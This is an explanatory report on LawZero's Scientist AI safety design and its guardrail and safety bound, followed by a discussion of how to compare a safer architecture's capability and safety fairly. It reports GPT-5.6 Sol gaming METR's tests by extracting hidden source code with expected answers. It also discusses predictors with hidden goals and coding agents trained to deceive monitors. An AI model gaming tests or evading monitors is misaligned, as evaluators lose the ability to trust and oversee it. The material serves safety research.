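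Before training, a separate process contextualizes the data by labelling every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations include direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records that somebody said something, with the source and date. If a Flat Earth website claims that the Earth accelerates upwards, the dataset records only that the website made this claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor estimates its probability from all the other evidence. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing by explaining it instead of imitating it.

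**Consequence-invariant training** must never reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts a match he is playing in. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training score depends only on how well it fits a dataset that was complete before training began. Developers also must not choose between two saved versions by checking which did better after release.

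Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence invariance, based on swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent. In one toy example, a number moves left or right one step at a time, and the Predictor's own forecast influences the direction. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so it cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection is therefore limited by the symmetries of the situation. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their condition on training is hard to check from behaviour alone.

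**The guardrail.** Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event $H$, which the designers specify, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail uses the increase in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

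If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system returns "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% but estimates a 30% chance of serious harm if the user learns this. If the risk without the answer were 1% (an invented figure), $\Delta$ would be about 3.7, and any threshold below that would block the answer. This rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may not be true for a system that advises emergency doctors.

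### The safety bound

Training involves chance, so the same recipe can produce many different Predictors. A Predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if releasing its guarded answers over a whole deployment raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. Theorem 5.26 limits how likely training is to produce one:

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

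To define the two terms, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training loss, which measures a Predictor's overall distance from the ideal posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

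In every band, the dangerous share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the starting share, and the starting share is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. The average over all bands is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$.

Whether the bound is useful depends entirely on the numbers, and nobody has measured them. The values below are invented.

| $R_{\text{shell}}$ | $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Bound | Meaning |
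|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{3}$ | $10^{-9}$ | At most one training run in a billion yields a dangerous Predictor |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | At most one run in 100 does, which may be too many if the harm is catastrophic |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{7}$ | $10$ | The bound is empty |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 10 would hold for any training method, even one that always produced dangerous Predictors. The theorem's key requirement is only that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, so a trillion would satisfy it as well as two.

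Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, harming 100 users might require the Predictor to underrate the risk of 100 messages to each user, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

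But the number could be very different if the errors are not independent. A Predictor that hadn't learned that flattery can deepen a delusion would misjudge thousands of messages for the same reason. If one Predictor in 10,000 had this blind spot, and the blind spot was enough to cause the harm, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least $10^{-4}$ no matter how many separate errors the harm involved. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in an appendix, noting that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

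If the training data held too little evidence about flattery and delusions, the ideal posterior would also fail to anticipate the harm. The Predictor would then not count as dangerous, because the definition measures harm by what the posterior would expect, not by what happens to the users.

The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on consequence-invariant training. Since nothing in the training signal favours dangerous Predictors, training could concentrate on them only by accident. This is plausible, but it does not quantify $C_{\text{bad}}$.

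### What the authors prove and what they assume

The paper describes the theorem as "algebraic" once the reader grants the requirement about $C_{\text{bad}}$. It also proves that the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant, and that a Predictor which converges to the posterior will rarely be confident where the posterior is not. But it assumes that the Predictor does converge, and that a statement such as "this drug is safe" will keep its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor, even in fields where the training data consist almost entirely of people's claims.

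The ideal posterior must also be safe behind its own guardrail over a whole deployment, which checking one answer at a time does not guarantee. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, the guardrail's threshold is 0.05 and the system releases 1,000 answers. The guardrail blocks none of them, but if their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues state that developers have to check or assume this safety condition for each harm and each deployment.

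For readers who doubt the requirement about $C_{\text{bad}}$, the paper offers a simpler result that does not need it. If the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior as computing power grows, and the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. But training stops after a finite time, and this result does not show how long training must run before the system is safe.

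The argument covers only one threat, a Predictor that develops hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hostile inputs, several Predictors that interact, and agents that developers build around a Predictor. Stating these limits openly is good practice. Showing that a criminal could misuse an honest Predictor would not refute the theorem, but a buyer would still need protection from misuse and the other excluded threats.

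### Accuracy and capability

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but adds that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. Accuracy here means closeness to the ideal posterior. This is different from claiming that Scientist AI has no alignment tax, though readers could easily confuse the two. A very accurate Predictor could still cost ten times as much to run as a conventional system, or arrive two years after it.

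On capability, the paper argues that the Predictor could in principle reproduce everything a language model predicts, because contextualization adds labels to the data without removing any information, and one could ask the Predictor how probable each possible next word is for any unfinished text. But Bengio and colleagues call this an engineering requirement and say they have not verified empirically that current training methods meet it.

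Even a Predictor that met the requirement would match only a pretrained base model. Conventional systems are then trained further with reinforcement learning, but rewarding the Predictor for the results of its actions would violate the theorem's conditions. The proposal instead puts any goal-directed behaviour in the scaffolding, which people can inspect and the Predictor can check, and leaves the design of a full agent to later work. The safety argument therefore covers only the Predictor, while a comparison with today's tool-using systems would need an agent built around it.

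It is also unclear how much the system would cost to train and run. The Predictor does not start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to pay for pretraining again and for labelling the whole dataset. Careful answers may also take a lot of computation. If the system averaged over 20 sets of intermediate statements for the answer and for each of the guardrail's two harm estimates, one question would take at least 60 evaluations.

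The guardrail also brings a trade-off of its own, because a lower threshold blocks more useful answers as well as more dangerous ones.

### From a formal argument to a demonstration

A formal argument shows that a system will be safe if certain conditions hold. A demonstration has to show that a system somebody has built meets those conditions and does useful work. Testers can still use the argument to identify which conditions to attack.

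Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Researchers would create many Predictors from independent random starts, train some of them, sort them all by loss and search narrow bands of loss for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but they note that the search may miss dangerous Predictors, so finding none would not confirm it.

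The team would first have to define "many" as a number. It would also have to keep deliberate searching separate from random sampling, because a search can prove that a dangerous Predictor exists, but only a random sample shows how common they are. Even a large random sample may not be enough. If testers drew 1,000 untrained Predictors from a band and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%. Multiplying that by a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000 would give a bound of about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

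Drawing the sample would be hard because nearly all untrained networks have a high loss. Random starts would rarely supply a Predictor from the low-loss bands that training reaches. The paper mentions methods from statistical physics that might help, and a noisy form of training called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Testers would also struggle to decide whether any one Predictor was dangerous, since the definition relies on a posterior that nobody can compute. A sensible first experiment would use a small artificial world in which researchers can calculate the posterior exactly.

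Other experiments in the paper look easier. One would give the Predictor pairs of statements that differ only in form, such as "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The manufacturer stated that the drug lowers blood pressure". If the Predictor treats the two alike when the manufacturer is unreliable, contextualization has not worked. Similar tests would use paraphrases, translations and contradictions. To investigate $C_{\text{bad}}$, researchers could check whether quantities available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If they do, training could lead to the dangerous ones by accident. Another proposed experiment would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. This departs from the full design, but it would take far fewer resources to compare safety and reasoning with a conventional model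 this way.

In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues list much of this as future work, along with methods for approximating the posterior efficiently and safety cases for agents built on the Predictor. They also want to study whether adding noise during training lowers $C_{\text{bad}}$.

No published experiment appears to have trained and tested a Predictor. None of the three works listed in LawZero's *Research* on 25 November 2026 does so. The closest tested conventional language models and found that they could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The list omits the July paper, so it may omit other work too. Larger experiments may follow, since LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI.

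Independent criticism of the theorem is also hard to find. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses Scientist AI favourably as a set of design requirements for one component, but recommends independent verification and operational controls around it. An older, more general objection appears in the discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. One commenter argued that developers normally build a predictor by fitting a model to past observations, which gives it no reason to pursue goals. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because planning works in more situations than rules of thumb do.

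Bengio and colleagues answer a similar worry about hidden planners by arguing that a planner inside the Predictor would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. The disagreement is therefore again about $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$, and only experiments are likely to settle it.

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems, and a testable claim about that use would not need to cover the whole theory. The claim might be about Predictors with 1, 8 and 30 billion weights that check the actions of coding agents, some of which researchers have trained to deceive monitors. To use illustrative numbers, each Predictor would miss at most half as many harmful actions as a conventional monitor of the same size, trained with the same budget and source material, when both block 2%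 of harmless actions. Each Predictor would also score at most two points lower than the monitor on a fixed set of science and forecasting questions, and cost at most twice as much per check.

The claim would be refuted if the Predictor failed to meet any of these limits at any size. Testers should also record whether its errors share a cause. If most of them do, the Predictor might still pass, but the result would weaken the case for a tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$, which depends on harmful errors rarely occurring together.

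## Comparing capability on equal terms

A matched comparison gives the safer design and the conventional baseline the same compute (computing work), data, tuning effort, tools and scoring rules. Otherwise, a gap between their scores may come from a bigger budget or a more careful team rather than the architecture. Two very different designs never match in every respect, so testers have to decide which resources to hold equal and report the others.

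### Choosing a strong baseline

The team that proposes a new design often builds the baseline too, and has little reason to build it well. Research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, shows how much the quality of the baseline can matter. By 2025 many papers claimed that an alternative to AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet few developers of large models had switched.

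*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the claimed advantage over AdamW to poor baselines. Several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, a gain as large as most of the speedups the papers had claimed.

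The researchers then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. They varied the training data from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. On the smaller models they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping a change only if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error on text it had not trained on) by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. Only some settings needed new values as models and datasets grew, so they retuned those at intermediate sizes and fitted a formula to predict the best values for 1.2 billion weights. To check the formula, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

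No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as this well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. The remaining speed advantage did not show up in the models' abilities. With the most training data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% over ten benchmarks, and the model trained with Muon, one of the fastest alternatives, averaged 66.98%. Rankings also changed during training because some optimizers improved quickly and then levelled off, so a comparison should use finished models.

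A weak baseline would make a safer architecture look better than it is in the same way. If the baseline is half as efficient as it should be, a design that needs twice the compute will seem to need no extra compute. One remedy is for a separate team to build the baseline and be rewarded if it scores well. If several baselines are available, testers should use the best. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) followed this rule when estimating how much various add-ons improve trained models, even though doing so made the add-ons look less valuable.

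### Compute, parameters, money or time

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, by Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), is the standard early study of this kind for architectures. The researchers rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million weights. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor changes, came from the codebase the researchers were using, or made the model larger or slower. To check for errors in their versions, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

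Narang and colleagues tried to keep either the number of weights or the number of operations about equal across models, and also reported training speed. Some of their results show how much a comparison depends on which quantity is held equal.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Operations (trillions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 223 | 11.1 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
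| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 11.7 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 40.0 | 0.88 | 2.053 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 9.9 | 3.09 | 1.863 |

Comparing models with the same number of weights, also called parameters, favours designs that use the same weights many times, although weights are easy to count and determine how much memory a model needs. The Universal Transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, so it has well under half the weights of the standard model but needs almost four times the operations. A small planner that calls a checker 50 times per task would get a similar advantage.

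Matching compute prevents this, and outsiders can verify the number of operations without knowing what the developer paid for its chips. But matching compute favours designs such as the Switch Transformer, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. That model has five times as many weights as the standard one and needs 5% more operations, but a count of operations leaves out the memory needed to store the extra weights. It also leaves out how well a design suits existing chips. The Evolved Transformer, for example, needs 11% fewer operations than the standard model but trains 12% more slowly.

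Elapsed time matters most to a developer who is racing competitors. Comparing designs over equal elapsed time usually favours conventional ones, because engineers have spent years making chips and software run them quickly. The comparison can also favour a design made of many services, if the developer trains them all at once on many more chips.

Buyers care about money, and matching budgets can account for staff and data as well as chips. However, prices change and large companies negotiate discounts, so the same experiment may cost one team twice as much as another. Developers of a new design also have to pay for engineering that conventional developers paid for long ago. A team that matches budgets should therefore report one-off development costs separately from the cost of building the next copy.

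Matching compute is probably the best default, with the other three reported beside it. The count should include everything the design needs, such as labelling the whole dataset for Scientist AI or building the world model for Dalrymple's open agency. If the claim is about price or release date, the team should match money or time instead.

### The compute multiplier

At equal compute, a safer design will often perform somewhat worse than the baseline. The compute multiplier measures that loss by how many times as much compute the safer design needs to match the baseline's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the reciprocal of this quantity, for methods that save compute. If a new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches an old one with compute $C$, then $f(C)$ is the "compute-equivalent gain". A safer design with a multiplier of 2 has a gain of one half.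 Because $f$ may change with $C$, a team should always report the compute budget at which it measured a multiplier.

To estimate the multiplier, the team trains each design at several budgets and fits a curve to the losses. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is the reducible loss. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly it falls as compute grows.

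Suppose that the two designs have the same $E$ and $\alpha$, and that at equal compute the safer one has a 5% higher reducible loss, so $A_{\text{safe}} = 1.05\,A_{\text{base}}$. To catch up, it needs $m$ times the compute, where

$$A_{\text{safe}}\,(mC)^{-\alpha} = A_{\text{base}}\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \left(\frac{A_{\text{safe}}}{A_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, then $m = 1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65. A developer who could train the baseline for $10 million of compute would have to spend about $26.5 million on the safer design.

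The exponent is so small that modest differences in loss become large differences in compute. A 1% higher loss gives a multiplier of 1.22, and a 10% higher loss gives 6.7. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximation in which a 2% change in loss can shift estimated compute by 40%. Errors in the baseline are amplified in the same way. If poor tuning left the baseline's reducible loss 2% too high, a true multiplier of 2.65 would look like 1.8.

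The exponent and the irreducible loss, $E$, also have to come from the same fit. Researchers sometimes fit a curve without $E$, and its exponent applies to the total loss. Suppose the baseline's total loss is 2.00 and the safer design's is 2.10, or 5% higher. If $E$ is 1.50, the reducible losses are 0.50 and 0.60, and the safer design's is 20% higher. Applying an exponent of 0.05 to the total losses gives a factor of 2.65, while applying it to the reducible losses gives a factor of 38. A team that took its exponent from one paper and its value of $E$ from another could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

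Even a correct multiplier for loss may not reflect what a model can do. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a change called Sigmoid Attention on a model with 1.2 billion weights. The change raised the loss by only 2.4%, which about 1.6 times the compute would offset if the exponent were 0.05. But average accuracy on 12 benchmarks fell from 48.3% to 32.2%. A safer design that alters attention could have the same problem, so the team should also plot task scores against compute and find how much compute each design needs to reach the same score.

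### Data and tuning effort

Testers should train both designs on the same data and compare them at more than one amount of it. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon was the best optimizer with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but two others overtook it at eight times or more. If the safer design needs special labels, such as Scientist AI's distinction between facts and claims, the baseline should get them too, in a form it can use. Otherwise a benefit that comes from the labels will look like a benefit of the architecture.

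What equal tuning means is less obvious. Narang and colleagues kept nearly all settings fixed, arguing that a useful improvement should work without special tuning. To check whether this was unfair to the Universal Transformer, they tried 25 other configurations of it. Only two did better than the original configuration. The best lowered the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard model's 2.182.

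Zhao and colleagues defended the same policy five years later. They trained 19 modified transformers and a standard one with a single recipe, because tuning each model separately would make it unclear whether an improvement came from the design or the tuning. At 1.2 billion weights, only two modifications were better than the standard transformer after a correction for the number of tests. One of them failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

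A shared training recipe still favours the design it was written for. Wen and colleagues found that the best value for weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Qiu and colleagues questioned whether the new optimizers lose their advantage in larger models. When they adjusted the settings for model size using rules they derived, three optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the advantage soon disappeared.

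Most safety-motivated architectures differ from the transformer baseline far more than these modifications do, so a shared recipe would probably put them at a serious disadvantage. It seems fairer to give each design the same search method, number of trial runs and compute for those runs, and to publish every result. Even then, the baseline benefits from years of earlier tuning. The team can get some idea of how much this matters by plotting each design's best score against the number of trials. If the baseline stopped improving after 20 trials and the safer design was still improving after 100, the measured capability gap is probably too large.

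### Running costs, tools and human help

Two systems that take the same amount of computation to train may take very different amounts to run. This matters especially for designs made of several agents or services, which tend to use more computation per task. If such a system beats a single model that answers once, the extra computation may fully explain the difference.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested this by giving both kinds of system the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning. On questions that require linking several facts, single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems. The paper's partial explanation, from information theory, is that a message from one agent to another cannot contain more information about the original question than the first agent had, and may contain less. Ngo raised the same difficulty about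 dividing an essay between services. But the argument covers only how much information is available, and a short, clear message may still be easier for a model to use than a long history.

*PACE* (2026), a re-analysis of published comparisons, shows how much the choice of single-agent baseline matters. In one set of results, multi-agent systems beat a single chain of reasoning in 42% of comparisons. They beat self-consistency, which runs the same model several times and takes the most common answer, in only 25%. The second figure is somewhat unfair to the multi-agent systems, because the source gave only the best score for each single-agent method. However, two methods in which several agents debate or combine their answers beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points at comparable compute.

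*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations across six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and compute for each. Multi-agent systems did better when their way of coordinating suited the task. A system of services will therefore not always lose to a single agent, but its developers should have to show that it beats a single agent that uses as much compute per task.

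Equal tools means that both systems may use the same search engine, programming environment and files. If the safer design must work without some of these, for instance because its safety argument depends on having no internet access, the baseline should still keep them. Any capability the safer design loses as a result is part of its alignment tax.

Human help is easy to overlook because it often happens before the test. People may spend weeks writing a formal specification for one design or arranging a readable workflow for another. If experts spend 200 hours preparing the safer system for a set of tasks, the baseline's team should get 200 hours to write instructions and build tools for the same tasks. Testers should also record every correction, approval and restart during the test, because a system that finishes 75% of its tasks with ten minutes of human attention on each is not equal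 to one that finishes 75% alone.

### Matching the harness and the scoring

The software around a model, called a harness, can change its score more than a new model would. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, published scores for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result with the Standard one.

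OpenAI had made this point two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When its staff kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and condensed the history instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize now reports both results but considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies.

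Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but it was about eight times Sol's when both used the Standard harness.

For a safety-motivated architecture, the harness may be part of the design. Forty services with separate permissions cannot run inside software written for one agent, so a shared harness would remove the design being tested. Testers can give each team the same time to build its own harness and keep conditions such as memory, tools and number of attempts equal. The baseline should also get any useful feature that is unrelated to safety. If the modular assistant has an excellent system for storing notes, for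 example, the single agent should have it too.

Scoring rules need the same care. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored the same model answers to a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the rule that picks out the final answer from the text. The model's reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A design that answers with proofs or probabilities could easily lose points this way, so evaluators should check the automatic scores by reading a sample of answers from both systems.

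Cheating is harder to score. The research organisation METR (2026) measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR obtained three very different results from the same runs:

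| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

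The rule for scoring cheating can also decide whether a safer design looks competitive. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, the baseline properly completes 700, passes another 50 by cheating and fails the rest, while the safer design properly completes 720 and never cheats. If cheating counts as success, the baseline wins by 75% to 72%. If testers discard the 50 tasks on which the baseline cheated, it wins by 73.7% to 72%. If cheating counts as failure, the safer design wins by 72% to 70%. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for the main result, because a customer who asked for working software did not get it in those 50 cases. The team should choose the rule in advance and also publish the results under the other two rules.

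### Choosing tasks that can show a difference

A saturated benchmark, on which strong systems score close to 100%, makes almost any two designs look equal. If the baseline scores 99%, even a three-point margin allows the safer design to score 96%, which means failing four times as often. Very hard tasks have the same problem, because two systems that both score 2% also look alike. A reasonable aim is a set of tasks on which the baseline succeeds 30% to 80% of the time. The team can estimate that rate with a small pilot, as long as it leaves the pilot tasks out of the final test.

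A capability test's difficulty has to suit both systems. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, sets its difficulty levels using one model's success rate. On English cipher puzzles adjusted for a Qwen model, that model solved 55% at the middle level, while a DeepSeek model solved 91%. A test adjusted only for the baseline could be too easy or too hard for the safer design.

Short tasks can hide weaknesses that matter in longer work. Suppose the baseline gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and the safer design 98.5%. That half-point difference would probably go unnoticed on single steps. But if one mistake ruins a job of 100 steps, the baseline finishes about 37% of jobs and the safer design about 22%. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the gap may be smaller, but only long tasks will reveal it.

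The task set should also include work that is hard to divide. Translating 30 separate documents suits a system of services well. Tracing a software fault that appears only when several programs interact is harder to divide, as is preparing accounts when an invoice found on the last day changes a decision made on the first. To identify such tasks, testers can ask skilled people to do half of each task and then hand it to a second group with written notes. If the second group does much worse than people who did the whole task, the task does not split well. The team should decide beforehand what share of the test these tasks will make up and report their results separately. Otherwise, a good average may come entirely from the tasks that are easy to divide.

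### Testing for non-inferiority

Researchers often test whether two systems differ, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that they are equally good. This doesn't follow, because a small test will miss even a large difference. Suppose each system attempts 500 independent tasks and succeeds about 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval on the difference extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.057$$

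or 5.7 percentage points, on either side of the measured value. If the baseline scores 72% and the safer design 69%, the difference is not significant, but the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to 8.7 points. A company that reported "no significant difference" here might be selling a much weaker product.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the safer design is worse by at least the margin $M$, and the design passes only if the results rule this out:

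$$(\hat p_{\text{base}} - \hat p_{\text{safe}}) + 1.96 \times \text{SE} < M$$

Here $\hat p$ is each system's measured success rate, and SE is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between samples of tasks. With a three-point margin, the 500-task experiment would fail even if the two systems scored the same, since 5.7 is more than 3. If their true success rates were equal, the team would need about 3,700 tasks per system for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

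The same test applies to the imaginary coding assistant with 40 services. At 30 billion weights, it scored 71% on 4,000 tasks, within three points of the baseline's 73%. But if the two systems' results are independent, the interval for the difference extends to almost 4.0 points, past the three-point limit, so these results do not show that the assistant is competitive.

Giving both systems the same tasks and comparing them item by item can make the test much more precise. The standard error is then

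$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - d^2}{n}}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of tasks on which exactly one system succeeds, $d$ is the difference in success rates and $n$ is the number of tasks. If the assistant and its baseline disagree on 10% of tasks, the interval reaches only 2.98 points and the assistant just passes. If they disagree on 25%, it reaches 3.55 and the assistant fails.

Singh looked at 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed copies of them, and estimated that pairing typically cuts the number of tasks needed to about a quarter. Two different architectures will probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so the saving would be smaller. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance or released the item-by-item results needed to check the claim.

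A margin can be so wide that passing means little. *NOLLI* uses a ten-point margin to judge whether models do equally well in English and Korean. Four models showed statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points, and the paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A ten-point margin may be reasonable for checking that two versions of a puzzle are about equally hard, but few customers would consider a coding assistant competitive if it failed ten more tasks in every hundred.

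*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data support. A team could do the same alongside its chosen margin, so that a buyer with stricter needs can judge the result. For example, if both systems scored 70% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the team could say with 95% confidence that the safer design was less than 4.8 points worse. This uses a one-sided bound, which is slightly less strict than the test above.

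These calculations assume that tasks are independent. Fifty faults in the same program may all depend on whether a system understands one file, so they provide less evidence than fifty faults in different programs. The calculations also treat each trained system as fixed, although retraining the same design from a different random start gives a slightly different model. Zhao and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-weight baseline three times and concluded that gains of less than about half a point could be due to chance in training. Supporting a claim about a design, rather than about one trained copy of it, therefore requires training both systems several times.

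## Testing the claimed safety property

Safety failures may be rare, someone may be trying to cause them, and a capable model may avoid them only when its input suggests that it is being watched. Before testing, testers need an exact rule for what counts as a failure. The imaginary coding assistant with 40 services is allowed to exceed its permissions on at most 0.5% of tasks, but testers still have to decide whether listing the names of forbidden files counts, whether five violations in one task count once or five times, and how to treat tasks that the assistant abandons. Where possible, they should count violations using the computer's own access logs, which are more reliable than another model's assessment of what happened.

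The definition of failure can change which system looks safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model to 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, a much higher rate than GPT-OSS's. A single failure rate would combine the gibberish, which is a nuisance, with the failures to refuse, which are dangerous.

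### Why a general safety score will not do

Running an existing safety benchmark may not be an adequate substitute for this work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined what such benchmarks measure. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

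| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists known prompts for getting around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
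| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

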